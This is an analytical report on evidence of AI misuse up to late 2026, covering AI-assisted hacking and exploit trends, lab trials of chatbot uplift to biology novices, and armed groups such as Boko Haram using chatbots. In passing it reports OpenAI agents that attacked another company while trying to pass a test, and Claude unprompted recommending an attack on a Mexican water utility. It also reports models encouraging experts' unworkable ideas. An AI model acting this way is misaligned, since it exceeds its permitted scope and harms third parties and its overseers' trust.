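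By contrast, attackers are exploiting more flaws that the software's maker had already disclosed or fixed. Subtracting the zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves about 2.5 a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026, nearly three times as many. This fits what Google's analysts think attackers are doing with AI. Their chief analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

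The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google says only that attackers are possibly using AI to exploit known flaws faster. Disclosures also doubled, partly because defenders used AI to search for flaws, so attackers had far more known flaws to choose from. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. These attackers may have used AI themselves, but they benefited from its discovery of the flaw either way. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google considers such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

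The counts could also be too low. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI is not yet good enough at finding important new flaws, or that states and brokers are finding many of them and not disclosing them. He thinks the second explanation is less likely. It can't be ruled out, though, because the Changsha group kept the exploits it developed in a private collection, and a zero-day enters the statistics only after somebody catches it in use.

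The US government has provided some confirmation from outside the AI companies. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security, since at least August. Their targets included financial, government, healthcare and energy organisations. This is good evidence that the use of such tools has spread well beyond a few experiments, although the alert, as Help Net Security describes it, doesn't include the number of victims. Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make the attackers easier to catch.

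Other statistics are harder to interpret. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency crime, counted a record 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and thinks AI contributed to the rise. It rates AI in ransomware, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, as only "emerging", but believes that most ransomware groups already use AI for phishing and for getting into networks. It is therefore hard to judge AI's effect from the total number of ransomware attacks. If nearly every group uses AI to write its emails, nearly every attack is AI-assisted, including those that would have happened without AI.

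The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches includes some of Anthropic's results on the 832 accounts, which makes it a weaker check on the developers' reports than it would normally be. Anyone who cites both as independent evidence of AI misuse may be counting the same people twice.

The strongest evidence against a wave of AI-assisted attacks comes from criminals' own conversations. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground and found little sign of widespread disruption. Criminals mostly used AI where they would once have copied code from a website or checked it for errors. Skilled criminals benefited most. Beginners had little use for AI coding tools because they could get ready-made scripts from other criminals. AI mainly affected activities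 that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and carrying out some romance scams.

Schneier (2026), in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, quotes a smaller study of more than 160 forum conversations, which had similar findings. Criminals were increasingly curious about AI, but they doubted how well it works and worried that using it could expose them.

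These findings are compatible with Anthropic's because Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary cybercrime underground, leaving out states and serious organised crime, while Anthropic picked out the most notable users it had caught. Hughes and colleagues also published in March 2026, before attackers took up ARTEX. Most likely, a fairly small number of capable attackers have gained a great deal from AI, while most other criminals have gained little. The exploit counts suggest that attacks really did rise during 2026, but AI's share of that rise is unknown.

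### Has AI caused a major disruption?

No major disruption of late 2026 seems to have been shown to involve AI. The closest candidate is a campaign in August against users of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the attackers used language models to test known flaws and draw up lists of targets, and then attacked hundreds of organisations. The article doesn't report that any hospital, bank or power company had to stop work.

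In September, Citrix fixed two zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting in NetScaler, a widely used network product. The published account of those attacks doesn't mention AI. A serious attack in 2026 did not necessarily involve AI.

An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, came closer to what people feared. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no experience of industrial control systems who was using Claude to look for targets. Claude found the utility's control interface without being asked to, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. AI helped the attacker find a target they probably would not have found alone, but it did not give them the ability to exploit it, and the attack failed.

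Much AI-written attack code doesn't work, so a large volume of it doesn't necessarily mean a large number of attacks. After the release of fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but none of them worked. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

### What happened to the sceptics' arguments?

Soon after Anthropic's August 2025 report, several experts explained in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* why they were not very worried. Some of their arguments have held up much better than others.

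Bruce Schneier, the security technologist whose blog quoted the forum study, said that when people told an AI to break into a network, the results were "not zero, but they're not great". He expected the technology to improve, and his assessment, though fair at the time, was soon out of date. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within weeks, and by 2026 ShinyHunters affiliates were giving agents a general goal and letting them work until they finished.

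Juraj Jánošík of the security company ESET thought AI was far from being able to act without a human giving it a purpose. He is still right about misuse, because a person supplied the purpose in every criminal case above. The Hugging Face breach fits his view less well, because OpenAI had given its agents a test to pass and they attacked another company without being told to.

The first of two arguments from John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI was that attacking critical infrastructure is extremely difficult and requires a lot of independent action in unfamiliar systems. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but no attacker is known to have used such an ability to shut down a power grid.

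He also argued from the base rate of damage. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, may have been the most costly cyberattack in history, at about $10 billion. Other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't contradict this. Even if AI doubled the number of large attacks, most would still do less than $1 billion in damage.

Schneier also predicted that AI would eventually help defenders more than attackers, because defenders fix the flaws they find, but that the period before then would be "kind of scary". The evidence so far better fits his prediction about that earlier period. Defenders are finding many more flaws, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can now use AI to work out from the fix how to attack everyone else.

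Murray's question has at least a partial answer in the economics of cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues describe an industry of small start-ups that adopt new technology slowly, with little money to invest and no legal protection if the business fails. Most already had scripts and services that worked, so a chatbot that could write code was less useful to them than its test scores suggested. An agent that can run an intrusion for hours, however, replaces work they would otherwise do or pay for, and notable cases became more frequent once such agents were available.

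### Why did misuse come sooner in hacking than in biology?

AI can do much of a hacker's work itself because a hacker's tools and targets are already on computers. An agent can write an exploit, launch it and collect the results without anyone doing physical work. In biology, somebody still has to obtain and handle materials, however good the AI's advice is. Anthropic found nothing fundamentally new in the attacks it examined, but AI had reduced the human labour they required.

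Hackers also don't need most of their attacks to succeed. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an attack on a randomly chosen company has a 1% chance of success. Someone who tries 300 companies has a 95% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and can expect to get into three. If AI lets that person try 3,000 companies in the same time, the expected number rises to 30, even if each attempt is no better than before. One criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies with similar methods in four days. He failed to get what he wanted most, access to an unreleased Claude model, but each failed attempt had taken him very little time.

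An unreliable model is also more useful when each attempt takes little time and effort. When Claude gave GTG-1002 passwords that did not work, the group could find out by trying them. Someone growing a pathogen from a chatbot's instructions may wait much longer to discover a mistake and may not be able to tell which step went wrong, so an error rate that hackers can tolerate could ruin a biological project.

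Finally, hackers had a market to sell to. Hughes and colleagues describe how cybercriminals have divided their work among specialists since the 2000s. Some break into systems and sell the access, while others rent out networks of hijacked computers. A person who uses AI to steal passwords doesn't need a plan for the rest of the crime, because they can sell the passwords to somebody else. Criminals even sell stolen access to AI models, and Mandiant has seen victims billed more than $100,000 in a single day. No such market appears in the biological cases, where the doctor in Gujarat allegedly depended on one handler.

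Attackers' motives also help explain why so many attacks have not caused a catastrophe. Extortionists want victims who can still pay them, so most have little to gain from destroying a company or shutting down a city. The state-linked groups in Anthropic's reports were mainly after information, and spies usually want their victims' systems to keep running.

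## Did capability tests overstate the practical help models give?

Capability tests probably did overstate how much the models of mid-2025 could help beginners in practice. Developers had tightened their safeguards partly because models were beating experts on written questions about biology. One of the researchers behind the main laboratory trial on this question notes in a 2026 post for METR that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But an attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out weeks of delicate work and then use the result, and failure at any of these steps ends the project.

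Some of this depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

Help with one step may do little to shorten a whole project. Suppose a weapons project takes 50 weeks: 5 for research and planning, 10 for getting materials, 30 for laboratory work and 5 for preparing the attack. A chatbot that cuts research and planning from 5 weeks to 1 would shorten the project by only 8%, to 46 weeks.

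The chance of success depends even more on which step gets the help. Suppose the attacker has an 80% chance of getting the plan right, a 30% chance of obtaining the materials, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of using the result as intended:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.24%

Perfect advice on planning would raise the first figure to 100%, but would raise the total only from 0.24% to 0.30%. Help that raised the laboratory figure from 2% to 20% would raise the total tenfold, to 2.4%. AI can't add much to the easy steps, which people can already manage with a search engine, but it could matter for the hard ones.

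### What did beginners manage in a laboratory?

The best evidence on the laboratory step comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were assigned to use language models as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

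Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to work out which procedures to follow and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. The virus could not replicate by itself, which made it safer to work with.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The results for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

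| Task | With language models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. People with access to the models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Across all the tasks, they got further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

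Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that the success rate for a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models as with the web alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with no help, and a success rate much more than two and a half times the web-only rate looks unlikely.

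Active Site explains the low completion rates as in the invented example, by treating the chance of finishing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. But multiplying the percentages in the table gives 2.0% for the group with models and 1.2% for the other group, well below the actual rates. The actual rates were higher partly because participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce the virus, and probably also because some people were good at laboratory work with or without AI. An attacker who persists with such a project may be more like those people than the average participant.

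Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks, and five of those nine did so without AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, thinks nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. That is a fair point about how hard the biology is, but it would apply even if chatbots did not exist.

### What could the trial not detect?

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would miss even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

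The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, the DNA task was simpler than real work of its kind, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. Active Site adds that scientists generally consider the virus in the trial simpler to build than influenza.

Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. A motivated attacker could practise for longer. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

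The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on its advisory board. Developers might welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they had little room to bias the result.

### Did anyone predict the result?

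Parry and colleagues, whose outbreak forecasts appeared earlier, had asked their 77 respondents to predict the trial's outcome. The median respondent expected 12% of the web-only group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts were in between. Each group of forecasters was small, so their ranking could partly reflect chance.

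Virologists overestimated the beginners most, but they expected a fairly small benefit from AI. Their two medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The virologists' main error therefore seems to have been underestimating how hard their own work is for a beginner.

After learning the result, 65 people answered a second survey. Parry and colleagues counted 26 who lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 who left them unchanged and nine who raised them, yet their summary says that most people slightly lowered their forecasts.

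The respondents also said how their estimates would change if a future trial found a much larger effect. If 25% of beginners with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 would a little more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

One simple interpretation of these numbers is that a share *s* of the risk rises fivefold and the rest stays the same. Then (1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so *s* = ⅓. The forecasters answered as if about a third of the risk came from people whose abilities would grow in this way, and the rest from other sources, such as laboratory accidents and attackers who are already skilled.

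They did not expect the larger effect soon. They predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of the group with models would finish, rising to 11% by 2030.

### Why do written tests and laboratory work disagree?

Beginners gain much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer than on lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws this contrast from the wet-lab trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers eight sets of computer-based tasks. In the 2026 study, access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%. The benefit disappeared on long-form virology questions, where people with models scored 0.53 and people without them 0.58.

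A literature review posted on an online forum in mid-2026 found 11 relevant trials comparing people with and without language models. The two laboratory trials it covers tested beginners, 10 in one and 153 in the other (by Hong and colleagues), and neither found a statistically significant benefit overall. Results on written tasks were more mixed than the computer study's main finding suggests. Models helped a great deal with short test questions, but trials in which people wrote attack plans often found small or uncertain gains. Some participants used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so their results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

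People may not get all the help a model could give them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that beginners with language models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The models tested alone may be newer than the ones the beginners used, which would explain some of the gap. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. People with and without access both named YouTube as their most useful resource.

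Beginners are also less likely than experts to notice when a model is wrong. Joe Torres, another author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gave a clearer picture of how often this happened by analysing participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. They could make this choice entirely on a computer.

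Sixty people in the group with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right pieces. Many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 33 who used the right pieces in their last attempt. Of those, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the physical work could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

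If all 60 had made the right choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The analysts come from RAND, a US think tank, and SecureBio, which developed the virology test and so has some stake in whether such tests are predictive. But the notebooks are good evidence that bad advice caused some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. A developer can correct a model's mistakes in its next release, whereas a lack of tacit knowledge may persist for years.

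Computer tests can also understate what a model can do. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure. All three real experiments worked, a higher success rate than in simulation, probably because the researchers showed the model its error messages until the instructions ran. Using a robot also removes much of the need for manual skill, though an attacker would have to get access to one.

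Test designers have recognised some of these problems. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions in biology tests are no longer informative, and that recent models have improved mostly on the difficult ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI thought that earlier tests, which rely on images chosen for scientific papers, might miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

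### Does capability tell us much about harm?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that high test scores are a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. They expect those effects to arrive gradually, as electricity's did, because people have to build useful products around a new capability and then change how they work. One of their examples is the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates. The exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can practise law.

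Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which argues for measuring *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, as Hong and colleagues did. The result Hong and colleagues found for beginners in mid-2025 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

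The argument about slow adoption seems less convincing for misuse. A hospital may need years to change its procedures around a new tool, but a lone attacker has no colleagues to retrain and no regulator to satisfy. Some hackers handed much of their work to AI agents within months of the agents becoming available.

Measuring marginal risk also takes longer than releasing a model. According to METR, the laboratory trial needed the full attention of four people for over a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR recommends running such trials about every six months and preparing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable only if a developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which isn't possible once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

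Comparing a new model with an existing one can also hide a growing risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help.

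Comparing two models does not by itself show how much either adds to a web search. Suppose developers release ten models in turn, each 10% more helpful than the best tool before it. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as helpful as the tools available before the first (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem because it measures against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

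### Would experts or newer models change the result?

Beginners may be the wrong people to test. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thinks people with advanced biology degrees might be more likely to benefit from AI.

The evidence so far comes mainly from written plans. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists using its Opus and Mythos models worked faster and wrote better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet. But every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail, and when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it. The forum review found no trial that measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory.

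There is some evidence that models can improve laboratory work when they get real results back. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard laboratory method over several rounds of experiments. OpenAI reports that the method became 79 times more efficient. This shows that a model can contribute a useful new idea, but not that it would improve a whole project by the same factor. If the method already worked well enough for an attacker's purpose, the improvement might make no difference.

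The evidence that newer models give practical help is stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They also handled badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask, much better than the older models did. But correct answers in a replayed conversation don't show that a model could get someone through eight weeks of laboratory work.

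Some biologists think the remaining barrier is lower than it sounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that someone working without supervision can learn basic manual techniques in weeks and learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual covers. They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only the basic skills.

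The trial partly supports this. More than half of the web-only group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only about 6% of all participants finished the core tasks, so people who can learn individual techniques can still fail to complete a whole project.

The gap between easy steps and whole projects could also make a dangerous improvement hard to see coming. In another invented example, a project has three hard steps, and a beginner has a 5% chance of completing each. On average, one beginner in 8,000 would finish the project. If AI made the first step certain, one in 400 would finish. If it also solved the second, one in 20 would, and once it solved the third, everyone would. Each advance multiplies the success rate by 20, but almost everyone still fails until the third step is solved. A trial with 77 people per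 group might record no successes until AI had solved two of the three steps.

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected risk to rise more evenly with beginners' success than it does in the example. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of beginners finished the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. They may be right that real improvements will be more gradual.

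Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but no results appear to be public as of December. Without them, it is unclear whether the mid-2025 finding holds for current models.

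## Why have attackers who use AI kept to conventional weapons?

One explanation for the lack of catastrophes is that hardly anyone wants to make a weapon that would kill thousands of strangers. Without such a person, nobody would die even if a model could guide a beginner through all of the laboratory work. People who do want to kill usually choose something cheap and familiar, such as a gun, a car or a homemade bomb, so that is what they ask a chatbot about.

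Most of the evidence on this question used to come from individual plots and propaganda. Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, which Cambridge University published in July 2026, added better evidence by describing how an armed group with thousands of victims had organised its use of AI.

### What former Boko Haram members described

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with the 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. The movement has split into two rival factions, and she spoke to people from both. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to the Islamic State network, and the other faction is usually known as JAS or simply Boko Haram. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

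HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises in detail what they told her. Foreign jihadists came to ISWAP's camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use chatbots, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. JAS got its training through different contacts. Both factions then set up specialised AI units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each. The units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the chatbot accounts and the paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to pass their questions to their superiors.

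The factions used AI before, during and after their attacks. They asked it to identify captured military equipment, to help repair weapons and to improve their explosive devices. One former fighter said the group used to send 200 men into an attack and had lost 60 that way, but had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

In the best-known case, a chatbot helped fighters jump motorcycles over the trenches around Nigerian army bases. Their commander had seen a motorcycle jump in a film and asked the chatbot how his men could do the same. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* adds that they went on to take the base.

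Juelich describes all of this as conventional use. She writes that some former members said the group "had previously considered mass-casualty weapons", which she treats as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. HSToday's summary says instead that some former members "expressed openness" to such weapons, which describes their own attitudes. Neither statement means that anyone asked a chatbot for help with such a weapon, and ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has managed to acquire one.

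### How far can the interviews be trusted?

Ingram, who led the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, points out that the study consists of testimony. Juelich had no chat logs or forensic evidence, and nobody has shown that the fighters became more lethal.

One problem is that interviewees may misremember which ideas came from a chatbot. A commander who has just lost 60 of his 200 men might well decide to send fewer next time without asking a chatbot. If he did ask one, he may now remember the idea as the chatbot's. Because access was so restricted, some interviewees may also have been repeating what a superior told them the AI had said.

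Published accounts give different dates for Juelich's interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with training that continued into 2025.

Selection bias in the interviews matters more for the question of whether the group sought mass-casualty weapons. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich tells a reporter that even after almost a decade of working on the group, she had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. Those who did talk had all left the group. The most fanatical members, who might be keenest on such weapons, are presumably the least likely to leave and talk to a researcher. Former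 members also have good reason to play down any part they had in a mass-casualty weapons project, and leaders could have hidden one from mid-level commanders. The interviews are therefore much better evidence that the factions used AI for ordinary fighting than that they tried nothing else.

In the study's favour, members of two rival factions with different trainers gave similar accounts, so they are unlikely to have made them up. Juelich also interviewed each person about twice on average, which let her go back over earlier answers.

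In one place, her report seems to claim more than interviews alone can establish. HSToday notes that the study does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS International quotes a passage saying that several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, that no single improvement would have allowed.

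According to ASIS International, most of the AI use the study describes dates from 2024, the year before developers made their first precautionary declarations about weapons. The factions may have kept to bombs partly because the chatbots of 2024 offered little help with other weapons, which limits what the study can prove about their preferences.

### How often do armed groups try chemical or biological weapons?

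Attacks by non-state groups using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were already rare before chatbots existed. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of ideologically motivated cases from 1990 to June 2024. It contains 593 events, including plots that were abandoned or stopped by police. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, about eight a year worldwide.

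Attackers used chemicals in 83.5% of the 284 cases and biological agents in only 28, or fewer than one a year. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin, such as ricin, rather than something that can spread from person to person. The alleged ricin plot in Gujarat, which came after the data end, fits this pattern.

These weapons have also killed fewer people than their reputation suggests. Binder counts at least 546 deaths from chemical, biological and radiological effects over the whole period, though the true number is probably higher because 28 attacks lack a reliable count. ASIS International puts the death toll of the conflict involving Boko Haram alone at about 43,000, nearly 80 times as many. That figure covers the whole war, not just the group's own attacks, but a group can evidently kill many people with rifles and bombs.

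The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. The database relies on public sources, so it misses plots that governments kept secret. It is a fair guide to the base rate before AI, but it covers only the first 19 months after ChatGPT's release, so it is nearly useless for measuring AI's effect.

Binder's team also keeps records of individual attackers, including ordinary criminals. Twelve individuals each killed five or more people with chemical or biological agents or similar materials, killing 203 people in all. All twelve had a criminal rather than an ideological motive, and only one was known to have an advanced education. If people with so little training can do this, lack of skill can't be the only reason terrorists so seldom try.

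The other finding is that, of 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot instead. A British couple, for example, first planned a ricin attack and then turned to a bomb. They wanted to kill people and cared less about how. But attackers can switch in either direction when one method looks too hard. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney switched from a chemical plan to a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and went back to a chemical plan before the authorities stopped it.

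Islamic State's record is also evidence that jihadist groups don't avoid such weapons on principle. Its chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017 made up one of the three surges in the database, and its predecessor's attacks in Iraq in 2007 made up another. At least 43% of attacks in the database took place in or near an active insurgency. Binder thinks insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist cells. He found that their chemical attacks had become more sophisticated over time, but he saw very little sign of biological work. ISWAP gets its AI training from the Islamic State network, so it probably kept to conventional weapons more because they were available and useful in Nigeria than because of any moral limit.

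### Aum Shinrikyo had the money, the scientists and the intent

The third surge came from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. Aum is the standard example of a group that wanted mass-casualty weapons. It had thousands of members and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited science graduates, and its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

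Aum tried biological weapons first. In the early 1990s it made several attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, and as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain.

The group had more success with nerve gas. An attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people. On March 20, 1995, members released the gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. A fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020. Aum had planned to produce nerve gas on an industrial scale, but its factory never worked as intended. The group made the gas for the subway attack in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid.

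Thirty days after Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, two Americans with no laboratory and very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. The bomb killed more than seven times as many people as Aum's two nerve gas attacks combined, so a practical attacker who compared the two cases would have chosen the truck bomb.

Aum partly supports the explanation, because groups with its ambitions are very rare and even Aum killed far fewer people than it hoped. But unlike the plotters who gave up on an unusual weapon and built a bomb, Aum kept going for years and turned to chemical weapons when its biological ones failed.

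It is also unclear how much a modern chatbot would have helped Aum. Some of its failures seem to have come from errors of knowledge that a good model might have pointed out. Others came from haste, secrecy and a leader, Asahara, whom nobody dared to contradict. A chatbot could have done little about those problems, and might have made them worse by agreeing with him. Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, complain that most scholarship on this kind of terrorism relies on theorising or on a few prominent cases. Aum is probably the most overused of these, so it would be unwise to base a general rule on it.

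### What makes terrorists adopt a new technology?

Research on terrorist innovation explains why chatbots spread quickly through Boko Haram while unusual weapons did not. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, reviews this research and applies it to Islamic State. It draws on the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who found that extremists typically adopt technologies that are easy to get, fairly cheap, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. It helps if anyone can buy them in a shop.

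Chatbots and small drones meet almost all of these conditions, but a laboratory for growing pathogens meets hardly any. AI can make the instructions easier to get without making the weapon cheaper or simpler. Cronin's criteria therefore predict roughly what Juelich found, that attackers adopted AI quickly but used it for conventional weapons.

Groups also learn by trial and error. Islamic State built increasingly deadly car bombs in Iraq and Syria by constant experiment. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse because so many of the skilled engineers had died. Most of the group's knowledge had evidently been in their heads. The AI units in Nigeria might make such losses less damaging, since HSToday notes that the capability no longer depends on any single member. But a chatbot can't replace an engineer's practical experience.

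Islamic State supporters usually try a technology before the leadership endorses it. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the statement as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice was mostly banal and included using AI to think of business ideas, such as modest fashion. The threat in Nigeria at about the same time was far more serious than the magazine would suggest.

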